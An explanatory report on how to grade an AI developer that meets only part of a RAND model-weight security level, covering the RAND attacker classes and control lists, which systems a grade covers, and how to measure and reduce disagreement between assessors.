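# Grading an AI developer that partly meets a RAND model-weight security level

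## What the RAND levels are, and why partly meeting one is hard to grade

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which hold most of what the model has learned from enormous quantities of data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, proposes a way to describe how well a developer guards that file against theft. It sorts attackers into five classes, defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5), and lists for each level the security measures, or controls, that a developer would probably need.

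*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top level and takes the level's name from RAND. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by RAND's own researchers, extends the scheme from weights to research know-how. It renames the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel set for ideas and techniques. The 2024 report has no rule for a developer that has most of a level's controls but lacks the rest, and most developers who try to move up the levels will spend some time in that position.

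### Why anyone would steal the weights

Developing a frontier model costs far more than running it. Nevo and colleagues cite 2024 estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments, about four for every three words). An attacker who copies the weights doesn't need the data, computing power or research that went into making them. The attacker still needs the architecture (the structure of the model before training), but that is a much smaller secret, many more employees know it, and it may be possible to infer it from the weights. The attacker can then run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. If the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, the theft could harm the public as well as the owner's shareholders. By RAND's count,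 at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

Weights are also easier to defend than most of what an AI company knows. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a security team has a chance of noticing a copy moving across a network, and few employees need to read the whole file. RAND's levels therefore cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. They don't cover the secrecy of training data and source code, sabotage of the model, or misuse by paying customers. They also exclude models that developers publish openly, because there is no benefit in guarding one copy of a public file.

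### Five kinds of attacker and five levels

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes a single operation in terms of the people, time and money behind it, and includes everything the lower classes can do. RAND defines each security level by one of these classes.

| Attacker class | What stands behind one operation | The matching level |
|---|---|---|
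| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person with tools of their own, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less skill and money but real access | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
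| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

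The hedges in the right-hand column are RAND's, and they matter for grading. No level guarantees safety, and the claim for SL5 is the weakest relative to its attacker. RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations in question. In 2024 RAND thought no one could yet meet SL5, and expected that a developer would need help from the national security community to do so.

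Insiders enter RAND's threat model at SL3. RAND puts a disgruntled researcher with legitimate access in the OC3 category of attackers, alongside criminal gangs, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. SL2 leaves insiders out, though RAND remarks that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An SL3 rating therefore covers a developer's defenses against its own staff, which an SL2 rating does not. If a company has built most of SL3 but not the insider part, a rating of SL3 would credit it with protections it lacks, and a rating of SL2 would leave out the SL3 protections it has.

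### How RAND built the lists

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff at frontier AI companies, government security specialists and people who study insider threats. From those interviews and from published sources they drew up 38 attack vectors: distinct ways in which an attacker can advance toward the weights. An entry needed evidence of real use, or a majority of the experts who commented on it judging it new but likely, or several experts testifying to uses that are not public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

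- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials, for instance by tricking an employee
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the security system altogether, for instance through a forgotten second copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- getting at isolated networks or intercepting signals
- physical intrusion, up to and including a military takeover
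- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence: bribery, extortion, planting a candidate in a job

The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed in one operation using each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on to 5, which means above 80 percent. An operation succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, except that where a vector consists of defeating a particular defense, RAND assumes the defense is there. According to the press release from RAND (2024), for example, an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has a better than 80 percent chance.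 The published scores are rough. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion and says it is not an exact average.

These scores determine each control's level. A control goes in the level with the same number as the least capable attacker class that scores above 1 on the vector it defends against. Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day (a software flaw the vendor does not yet know about) scores 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 across the five classes, so defenses against it belong in SL2. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so the insider threat program appears in SL3. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from sources such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so protection against the simplest of them starts at SL4.

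Applied to RAND's whole table of scores, the rule adds vectors unevenly from level to level. Ten of the 38 vectors score above 1 for amateurs (OC1). OC2 adds five, OC3 adds fourteen, OC4 adds eight, and OC5 adds only military takeover. The largest step is to SL3, which adds vectors as varied as bribery and extortion, wiretaps, direct physical access to machines, and vendors who hold sensitive information. A developer is unlikely to close all of these at the same speed.

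Because the cut-off is at 1, a vector that RAND treats as infeasible for some class of attacker may still work up to one time in five. Nevo and colleagues note that repeated attempts raise the odds that one succeeds, and they estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of success and ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. A developer that meets every item on a level's list could therefore still lose its weights, so an assessor cannot treat a perfect score as zero risk and measure partial scores by their distance from it.

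RAND also used judgment in applying the rule. For example, sweeping the premises for unauthorized devices first appears at SL3, though amateurs already score 2 on planting portable devices. Nevo and colleagues say that the scores informed the lists but did not dictate them, and that they settled the contents through rounds of consultation, seeking reasonable compromises where experts disagreed. They also added controls for reasons that no single vector explains, mainly defense-in-depth, which means layering protections so that one failure does not compromise everything.

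The experts agreed on the lists of controls for SL1 and SL2. On SL3 they disagreed about details, such as whether the list should be slightly stricter or looser and whether to add or remove a few items. Their disagreements over SL4 and SL5 were fundamental. One view was that the SL3 list would stop every existing attacker, and another was that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts also agreed more about which controls belong on a list than about which ones contribute most to security. This makes partial compliance hard to grade, because the value of having nine controls out of ten depends on which one is missing.

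### The goal and the benchmark

Each RAND level has two parts that are easy to confuse, a security goal and a benchmark. The security goal is the outcome in the table above, that attackers of a given class will likely fail. Only this goal defines the level. The benchmark is RAND's informed guess, made in 2024, at the minimum list of controls for a system that meets the goal, and RAND expected to correct it.

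A developer might have every control on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang because one of the controls works badly, or because the gang found a way in that nobody had listed. Another developer might lack a listed control but stop the gang by other means. RAND allows for this second case, warning that the best setup for a given organization may differ from the benchmark. It says that the lists should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them.

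The benchmarks are cumulative. The SL2 list begins by requiring all SL1 controls, the SL3 list requires all SL1 and SL2 controls, and so on. One SL1 control is that computers lock their screens after a period of inactivity. Under a literal reading, a developer with elite outside testers, a hardened interface around its weights and two independent layers of security would fail SL1, SL2 and SL3 if it did not enforce screen locks. Probably nobody at RAND would grade a company that way, but an assessor who departs from the written requirement needs a reason.

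However, Nevo and colleagues call the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offer them for information only. The press release repeats that the benchmarks are guidelines, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attach the same warning to their own levels in 2026. Another RAND report, on how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, names four elements that a compliance regime needs: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. The 2024 lists come close to supplying the security requirements. They include no procedure for verification and no consequence for failure, so the lack of a pass mark is unsurprising.

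RAND left out precision deliberately. Nevo and colleagues weighed flexible frameworks, which let each organization set its own requirements, against prescriptive ones. Flexible frameworks allow two companies to reach very different ideas of what "secure" means, which is tolerable when only their own money is at stake. Prescriptive frameworks can draw an organization's attention away from its actual weaknesses and toward a checklist. Nevo and colleagues placed their benchmarks nearer the prescriptive end but did not make them binding. The benchmarks are specific enough that people will want to score against them, even though Nevo and colleagues say the levels are "not meant to be used as a standard".

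RAND says a benchmark can help show whether an organization's security "consistently falls short" of what experts expect at a level, rather than reaching similar goals in a slightly different way. Elsewhere, the researchers say the levels let organizations assess whether they "roughly meet the threshold". Both phrases suggest that a grader should look for a pattern of gaps and forgive an isolated one. But in the same passage as the first phrase, Nevo and colleagues point out that an otherwise comprehensive system can lose its weights through one less secure copy, and that investing against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Their summary adds that in most cases vulnerability to a single vector can compromise an organization. An isolated gap may therefore be a harmless variation or enough to expose the weights, and counting gaps does not show which it is.

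### Three grades for the same developer

RAND's overview of SL3 contains forty items besides the requirement to meet the lower levels. Suppose a developer has 34 of them, along with everything on the SL1 and SL2 lists.

An assessor can call this developer SL2. The cumulative clause and the word "minimum" both support that reading, because the SL3 list gives the least that SL3 requires and the developer has less. The label is defensible, but it gives the developer the same grade as a company that has done nothing toward SL3.

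A grader could also call the developer "almost SL3", which fits RAND's language about rough thresholds and patterns of shortfall, but nobody has defined "almost". The six missing items might be details that an expert would excuse. They might equally include the insider threat program and the software interface that keeps authorized users from copying the weights, in which case it is hard to see how the system nearly stops an insider.

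The assessor can instead report that the developer meets 85 percent of the SL3 items, but that figure depends heavily on what is counted. SL3 includes the lower levels, so one could fairly add their items too, 26 for SL1 and 40 for SL2. The same developer would then meet 100 of 106 items, or 94 percent. The items also vary greatly in size. One requires the developer to keep a risk register, while another requires it to implement all of NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard with many requirements of its own. The level itself is defined by the chance that the attacker fails, and having 85 percent of the controls does not mean stopping 85 percent of attackers.

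RAND's advice on moving up the levels makes such mixed cases more likely. It recommends that organizations put "mature and effective versions" of one level's controls in place before they spend heavily on the next. But those that must reach several levels within a few years may have to start early on slow items from higher levels. A developer following this advice could be building SL4's isolated weight storage while parts of its SL3 list are still unfinished. Under the cumulative clause, it would be at SL2 and get no credit for the isolated storage, even though that may be the strongest protection its weights have.

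## Choosing the control list and the systems to be assessed

An assessor grading a developer against SL3 in late 2026 can choose between two RAND texts. SL5 also has a draft standard written outside RAND. These texts differ so much in length and coverage that percentage scores on them are hardly comparable. The assessor must also decide which of the developer's systems the grade will cover, because a control can work in one part of a company and be missing in another.

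### Three texts to mark against

RAND's 2024 report lists its benchmarks as short labels in a table and explains them in an appendix. The appendix is better to grade against because some labels are too vague to judge. For example, one SL3 label for the security team is "General increased capacity (compared with SL2)," which the appendix defines as at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger.

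A single label can also cover several rules. Under the SL3 label "Protocols and policies for sensitive interactions", the appendix lists at least five:

- caps on the number of people with each kind of access to the weights: 100 with output-limited access, 50 with access on an isolated network, 20 who can make copies
- no access to the weights for third-party services
- no permanent access rights for anyone
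- approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code
- a security review before any sensitive action

An assessor could reasonably count this as one control or five. The total of forty SL3 items comes from counting labels, and counting the rules in the appendix would give a much higher number.

RAND does not rank the forty items, but its comments on SL3 suggest that some matter more than others. It calls it critical to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and to harden the interfaces to them, and it describes layered defenses as foundational. It acknowledges that many experts think honeypots (decoy systems that raise an alarm when touched) are ineffective, and it considers the AI-specific measures less reliable than most of the others. In a plain count, a missing honeypot lowers a developer's grade as much as a failure to harden the interfaces.

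RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains a much longer list for that one level. The researchers adapted its 262 controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security and privacy controls (NIST SP 800-53). The controls address 31 attack vectors that the researchers class as highly feasible, and a developer is meant to put the controls in place step by step within six to twelve months. RAND's 2024 scores put about thirty of its 38 vectors within reach of the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. The two control lists probably guard against much the same threats, but an assessor should not assume that they match.

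RAND's summary of the report presents the 262 controls without ranking them, and it gives no rule for dropping or altering a control and no method for assessing one. An assessor who uses the list should settle all three points in writing before marking anything, because each can change the score.

Many controls in SP 800-53, the parent catalog, contain blanks for the organization to fill in. CSF Tools' *RA*, an online copy of the catalog's section on risk assessment, begins with a control that requires an organization to write a policy and send it to "organization-defined personnel or roles". Nobody can grade that control until someone has named the personnel. If a control on sweeping for hidden devices left the frequency blank, a developer that wrote in "quarterly" and swept every quarter would pass, while one that wrote in "monthly" but swept only quarterly would fail with exactly the same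 protection.

A ranking of controls can also mislead an assessor who uses it as a set of weights. An older edition of the catalog assigned priority codes, from P1 to P3, so that organizations would first install the controls on which others depend. In its explanation of the codes, reproduced online as *security control baselines*, NIST warns that following this order implies no defined level of risk reduction until every control in the plan is in place.

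The SL5 draft poses a different problem, because its control list is incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning a set of additions and changes to controls that an organization already uses. The web edition, updated in June 2026, lists 43 controls in ten families. This first version covers only work that takes years, such as constructing facilities, ordering hardware and building up the organization's own capabilities. SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which Thiergart and colleagues plan to map in later versions. The 43 controls do not appear to include the construction rules for secure buildings, which are in a separate chapter because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent.

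A developer could therefore meet all 43 controls and still lack ordinary protections. Besides weights, the draft also covers research software and model inputs and outputs, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. The share of the 43 controls that a developer meets measures early preparation for SL5, and it would be a mistake to report it as a share of SL5.

Other overlays need the same care. NIST (2026) outlines an overlay for predictive AI that includes some enhancements without the basic controls they strengthen. NIST assumes that the organization's underlying IT system already has those controls, so an assessor using such an overlay has to check this separately.

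The percentage of controls a developer meets depends on which list is used. A developer that lacks six controls meets 85 percent of the forty SL3 items in the 2024 table, but it would meet 98 percent of a list of 262. In practice, the number of gaps would probably change with the list too. The insider threat program, for example, is one label in the 2024 table, but a list adapted from SP 800-53 would probably divide it among several controls, because SP 800-53 has separate families for personnel security and program management.

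### Whole standards inside a single item

The 2024 lists include several entire standards. SL3 requires NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent" and includes, as a future item, the measures in Level 3 of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's program for approving cloud services, and Level 3 of SLSA, a specification for protecting software from tampering while developers build and distribute it.

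NIST SP 800-171 is a set of rules for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It has roughly a hundred requirements, on which US defense contractors receive a score out of 110. If an assessor treats it as one item, a developer that misses five of the hundred requirements fails the item outright. Counting each requirement separately would expand the SL3 list from 40 items to about 139, with more than 70 percent of them from 800-171. General IT rules would then outweigh everything RAND wrote specifically to protect weights. It seems better to count the standard as one item and attach its detailed result, so that readers can see how large the shortfall is.

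RAND's SL3 item does not name a revision of the standard. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), the third revision, was published in May 2024, at about the same time as RAND's report. The assessor has to state which revision applies.

The assessor should also check which systems an 800-171 result covers before accepting it. Ross and Pillitteri wrote the 800-171 requirements to keep government information confidential on contractors' systems. A developer with defense contracts might have a good result for the few systems that hold government files while its weights are on different machines, and that result would show nothing about the security of the weights.

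The assessor grading a developer must also decide whether RAND's CMMC item counts. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, describes CMMC to contractors as a consistent way to establish, before awarding a contract, whether a company has the required protections. Depending on the case, the company assesses itself or an independent assessor does it. RAND wrote of "future implementation" because the Pentagon was still defining Level 3 in 2024, and added that it wanted only the security measures, not the assessment process. The Pentagon now runs the program, so the implementation RAND anticipated has arguably happened. If the item does count, a developer could lose two items for one gap, because CMMC builds on 800-171.

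Some 800-171 requirements also match SL1 or SL2 items, which means RAND already considers those measures necessary at the lower level. Multifactor authentication, for example, is both an SL1 item and an 800-171 requirement, so a developer without it would fail SL1 however well it met the rest of 800-171.

The SL4 items are larger still. FedRAMP bases its High tier on the High baseline of SP 800-53, which has 370 controls according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an online listing of the catalog, compared with 262 in RAND's whole SL3 framework. RAND applies SLSA to "all software used", so the number of checks depends on how many pieces of software the developer uses.

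### Which systems the grade covers

RAND designed its benchmarks around five environments in which a developer has to protect weights:

- model training
- research on large trained models, such as fine-tuning
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- public API deployment, in which customers send queries to a model that the developer runs
- on-premises deployment, in which a separate organization runs the model independently

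An assessor can grade company-wide controls once, because the company has one security team and one insider threat program. Controls on the weights need a separate grade for each environment, because each may hold its own copy. RAND's rule on centralized storage allows separate copies for training, research and production, and its rule on restricted interfaces applies to every interface to every copy.

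A developer that restricts its interfaces in four of the five environments has not met the control as written. Awarding it 80 percent would overstate its protection, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from the fifth environment.

Such a gap is likely in research. RAND notes that many workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally), allow full access to the weights. These workflows meet none of the three interface designs RAND recommends. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become less common. A copy on a laptop would fail even SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

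The research environment may be less exposed than a public API because only staff can reach it, but that is a weak reason to leave it out of an SL3 grade, since staff are among the attackers that SL3 should stop. A better reason is that the environment does not hold the weights being graded. RAND's research category excludes work on smaller models, so if a developer's researchers use only a much smaller model, the assessor could leave their environment out of the grade for the frontier model. The assessor therefore needs an inventory of where copies of the weights are before marking anything.

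An assessor can also grade one environment alone. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models and says developers can build them today with proven technologies. A developer that built one could truthfully claim SL5 for that facility. But if the same weights were also on an SL2 training cluster, a thief would target the cluster, and the facility's grade would be a poor measure of how well the weights were protected.

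On-premises deployment puts a copy of the weights under the customer's control, and the developer may know little about the customer's guards, device sweeps or background checks. RAND's appendix also has an SL3 rule that no third-party service may have access to the weights, which is hard to reconcile with giving another organization a copy. The assessor can either inspect the customer or state that the grade excludes this environment.

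Cloud providers often supply controls that the developer would otherwise have to build. At SL2, RAND accepts without further checks that a developer meets the requirement for guarded data centers if it keeps its weights in a standard cloud provider's data centers. At SL3, the developer needs a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, and RAND's example is Amazon's GovCloud rather than its standard service. The machines that hold the weights cannot be shared with other organizations, though cloud machines commonly are. The developer itself or a high-end professional security service must handle physical security, and the building's owner may not. It is unclear whether a cloud company that guards its own building would qualify.

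An assessor cannot reuse a provider's SL2 mark for SL3, because RAND's SL3 list also requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to have security commensurate with the developer's own. If the provider can show evidence of this, it seems right to give the developer full credit for the control, since the weights are equally safe whichever company operates it. If the provider offers only a general assurance, the assessor should record the control as unverified.

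### The example developer

To make the scoring rules easier to compare, this report applies them all to one invented developer. The developer meets every SL1 and SL2 control, and an assessor judges it on twelve of the forty SL3 items or parts of items. The control wording comes from the appendix to RAND's 2024 report because that report is the only one of the three texts that covers all the levels involved.

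| SL3 control | What RAND's appendix asks for | The example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized weight storage | A few centrally managed locations; staff cannot simply make another copy | Met |
| Guarded data centers | At least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space | Met |
| Multiparty authorization | Two people approve any change to sensitive code, with no way around it | Met |
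| Anomaly detection | Automated detection of signs such as jumps in traffic or long connections | Met |
| Compromise assessment | Frequent checks for an existing breach | Met |
| NIST SP 800-171 | The standard's measures, or equivalent ones | Met |
| Software inventory | Tracking of all installed software, with problem software blocked | Met |
| Advanced red-teaming | A simulated attack by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to code and employee credentials | Met |
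| Two independent security layers | Each layer should hold even if the other fails completely | Met |
| Restricted interfaces | Users reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder | Missing in research; present in the other four environments |
| Insider threat program | Background checks, repeated screening, training in reporting, warnings about consequences | Half built |
| Sweeps for unauthorized devices | Meticulous and routine, "e.g., monthly" | Quarterly |

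The developer meets nine of the twelve controls, or 75 percent. The figure rises to 96 percent if the assessor adds the 66 items from SL1 and SL2, or to 97 percent if the assessor instead keeps to the twelve controls but counts NIST SP 800-171 as a hundred separate requirements.

The three gaps are of different kinds. In the research environment, researchers can read and copy the full weights, access that SL3 should remove. The insider threat program has two of its four parts. The developer runs background checks on all employees and has trained them to report suspicious behavior, but it has not begun to screen people with access to the weights every six months or told employees what would happen to them after a breach. RAND gives monthly sweeps only as an example of "routinely", so careful assessors could disagree about whether quarterly sweeps fail the control.

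## Getting two assessors to agree on loosely worded controls

Two of the example developer's three gaps, the research interfaces and the half-built insider threat program, are easy to mark because RAND sets firm requirements that the developer has not met. The quarterly sweeps are harder because assessors could reasonably mark them either way.

If a grade depends on who did the marking, nobody can use it to compare two developers or to tell whether a developer improved from year to year. A developer could also shop around for a lenient assessor. Before adding up marks, an assessor therefore needs some idea of how much a second assessor's marks would differ.

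### Where RAND's wording leaves room

Many of the numbers in RAND's 2024 appendix are only examples, introduced with "e.g." They include monthly device sweeps, hourly sweeps for intruders, and deadlines for critical updates of two days on personal devices and seven on production systems. Some entries have no number. The whole entry on compromise assessment, the search for a breach that has already happened, is "Frequent compromise assessment." The example developer passed that control only because its assessor thought its checks were frequent enough.

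Other controls depend on a comparison. For the size of the security team, the appendix turns the comparison with SL2 into a headcount, but leaves open whether contractors count toward the team or the company's total. Suppliers' security must be "commensurate" with the developer's own, and the appendix does not say how to judge that. A developer that strengthens its own defenses could fail this control even if nothing changes at its suppliers.

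Vague adjectives are mainly a problem in the red-teaming control, which calls for a simulated attack by outsiders. RAND's table specifies an "elite external team" with "substantial funding". According to the appendix, the team should be "extremely capable" and the funding "significant", and such teams will commonly, "although not necessarily", include people from offensive security groups such as Google's Project Zero. One assessor might accept a well-known consultancy working for three weeks, while another might insist on people who have found serious new flaws themselves.

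RAND also leaves some decisions to the developer's own security team. It suggests three designs for restricting access to the weights, but says the team may decide that some are too weak or that others should be added. Under one design, staff use software that the security team has "certified as difficult to abuse". An assessor could accept the certification and pass the developer, or could repeat the review and fail the developer if the software is easy to abuse. Similarly, RAND requires each independent security layer to be "believed to remain secure" if the others fail, but does not specify whose belief counts.

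AI companies use the same kind of language in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about significant actions, including pausing development. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, often because their thresholds rested on words such as "severe" that nobody could measure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, but it limits what an outsider can check.

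### Two verdicts on the quarterly sweeps

Suppose Assessor A marks the sweeps unmet. RAND gives one interval for these sweeps, monthly, and the developer sweeps quarterly. If someone plants a device at a random moment and the next sweep always finds it, the device stays in place for about 15 days on average under monthly sweeps and about 45 days under quarterly ones, with a maximum of three months. SL3 should stop attackers whose whole operation lasts several months, so a single gap between quarterly sweeps could cover much of the operation. RAND's example interval for device inspections at SL5 is weekly, which suggests it expects intervals to shorten from a monthly starting point.

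Assessor B marks the same sweeps as met. The figure after "e.g." is an example, and RAND wrote firm figures where it wanted them, as with screening staff every six months. Sweeps on a fixed schedule are routine in the ordinary sense of the word. Failing a developer for missing an illustrative figure would also treat the benchmark as a compliance regime, which RAND says it is not.

Assessor A has the stronger argument about security, but Assessor B probably has the better reading of the text, and RAND's report does not settle which of them is right. Depending on whose grade is used, the developer meets nine or ten of the twelve controls (75 or 83 percent). The difference would matter more under a rule that requires every control.

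### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of controls on which two assessors give the same mark. It overstates how well they agree, because two assessors who both pass most controls will often give the same mark by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two assessors, corrects for this.

Suppose Assessors A and B each judge the same 100 controls, with these results:

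| | B marks met | B marks unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks met | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A marks unmet | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 controls, or 75 percent. To estimate how much of this is luck, imagine that each assessor kept the same overall pass rate but handed out marks at random. Both would mark a control met 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5 percent of the time, and both would mark it unmet 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 percent of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 60 percent agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

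kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two assessors' kappa is below 0.4. This is hard to see from their totals, because 75 percent and 70 percent look like nearly the same grade even though the assessors disagree about a quarter of the controls.

Kappa can mislead when a developer meets almost every control, as a developer close to a level does. Suppose both assessors mark 90 controls met and 2 unmet, and each marks 4 controls met that the other marks unmet. They agree 92 percent of the time, but they would agree about 89 percent of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. That is lower than in the first example, although the assessors disagree far less often. The low kappa does show that they rarely agree about which controls are missing, which is what a reader of a near-miss grade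 most wants to know. An assessor should publish the four counts along with kappa so that readers can tell whether a low kappa comes from frequent disagreement or from a small number of unmet controls.

Krippendorff's alpha divides the disagreement among assessors by the amount expected from chance and subtracts the result from 1. For the 100 controls in the table, observed disagreement is 0.25 and chance disagreement is about 0.40, so alpha is 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is the better choice when there are three or more assessors, when some of them mark only some of the controls, or when the marks have an order. If the marks include "partly met", for example, alpha can count met against unmet as a larger disagreement than met against partly met. Weighted kappa also makes this distinction, but ordinary kappa counts the two disagreements as equal.

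Neither measure is very informative with only twelve controls. If Assessors A and B differ only on the example developer's sweeps, they agree on eleven of twelve controls, and that one disagreement lowers kappa from 1 to 0.75. A useful trial needs either many more controls or several developers.

### How much assessors disagree in practice

RAND's 2024 report did not include a trial in which two people graded the same company. The nearest evidence on whether assessors agree comes from other kinds of security assessment.

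The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an industry method for rating the severity of software flaws. An evaluator answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS in their work to each rate four flaws from written descriptions. One question was whether an attacker exploits the flaw over a network or locally, on the victim's machine. For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, about 70 percent answered "network" and 30 percent "local". For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious document triggers, about 60 percent answered "local" and 40 percent "network". On Finn's coefficient, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, the answers for these two flaws scored 0.33 and 0.21, which Wunder and colleagues class as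 poor.

The participants' reasons resemble the argument over sweeps. The malicious file arrives through the network, but the damage happens in a program on the user's computer, so a careful evaluator could reasonably give either answer. Wunder and colleagues also found that errors were more closely related to which question was being answered than to the evaluator's experience or knowledge of the official documents. This suggests that a developer would gain more from clearer controls than from more senior assessors.

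Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68 percent of them changed at least one severity rating. Each person had rated four flaws, so if the changes were independent, a change in about one rating in four would produce that figure. Even so, a developer's grade may rise from one year to the next simply because an assessor changed their mind.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement over a typical control. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced evaluators had called problematic. The participants also worked alone, whereas an average CVSS evaluation involves about ten people, who may persuade one another. On the other hand, a CVSS question has two to four fixed answers and a published guide, while RAND's adjectives have neither.

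Security standards contain a lot of unclear text. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three US standards line by line, covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. They looked for places where an organization could follow the text exactly and still be insecure, and found 148 problems. Experts who worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these problems, confirmed 36 from experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3.

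In the tax standard, 41 of the 81 problems came from vague or missing detail. One rule requires a review of access policy every three years or after a "significant change", but doesn't define "significant" or name who does the review. An organization could decide that no change was ever significant. In the payment-card standard, ten problems were controls with no deadline or interval. RAND's "Frequent compromise assessment" has the same gap.

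The researchers also disagreed among themselves about four possible problems in the tax standard, each time over an ambiguous passage. They dropped another eleven after finding that a later section supplied the missing detail. An assessor who grades from RAND's summary table without the appendix could also wrongly conclude that a detail is missing.

*How to Hack Compliance* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), a second paper on the same project, reports that six researchers recorded, yes or no, whether they thought each control in the tax standard contained a security problem. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.815, and they treat anything above 0.8 as high. Smaller groups then reached about 0.80 on each of the other two standards. This shows that experienced people can agree closely on security judgments when they use a shared procedure. However, they were judging the quality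 of a text, while an assessor of an AI developer also has to judge people, machines and records.

### Turning a control into narrower questions

NIST publishes a companion guide for assessors of its SP 800-171 requirements, called SP 800-171A. The guide breaks each requirement into determination statements, narrow claims that an assessor can find true or false. It also lists what an assessor might examine, whom to interview and what to test. RAND's control on sweeping for unauthorized devices could look like this in the same style:

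| Determination statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer has a written list of places to sweep, including every room with machines that hold the weights | Examine the list and compare it with the inventory of weight copies |
| 2. The developer has a written procedure covering what to check and which devices are authorized | Examine the procedure; interview two sweepers separately |
| 3. The schedule leaves no more than one month between sweeps of any listed place | Examine the schedule |
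| 4. Over the past twelve months, staff carried out every sweep within seven days of its scheduled date | Examine the log; check a sample of entries against door records |
| 5. Sweepers find harmless dummy devices that the assessor has hidden | Test |

Statements 1 and 2 specify the meaning of "premises" and "unauthorized". Statement 3 replaces "routinely", and statement 5 directly checks whether the sweeps are meticulous, which no document could prove. Statement 4 measures lateness against the developer's own schedule so that a developer with quarterly sweeps does not fail two statements for one shortcoming.

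If the example developer satisfies the other four statements, Assessors A and B will now both find that it fails only statement 3. They will no longer disagree about what a word means, but they will still need to know whether failing one of five statements makes the control unmet or partly met.

Whoever writes the statements makes some of the assessors' judgments for them. For example, a drafter might reasonably add a sixth statement, that the developer investigates every device a sweep finds. But RAND's SL3 does not include this requirement, so a developer could object to failing an SL3 control over it. The drafter should mark such additions or leave them out.

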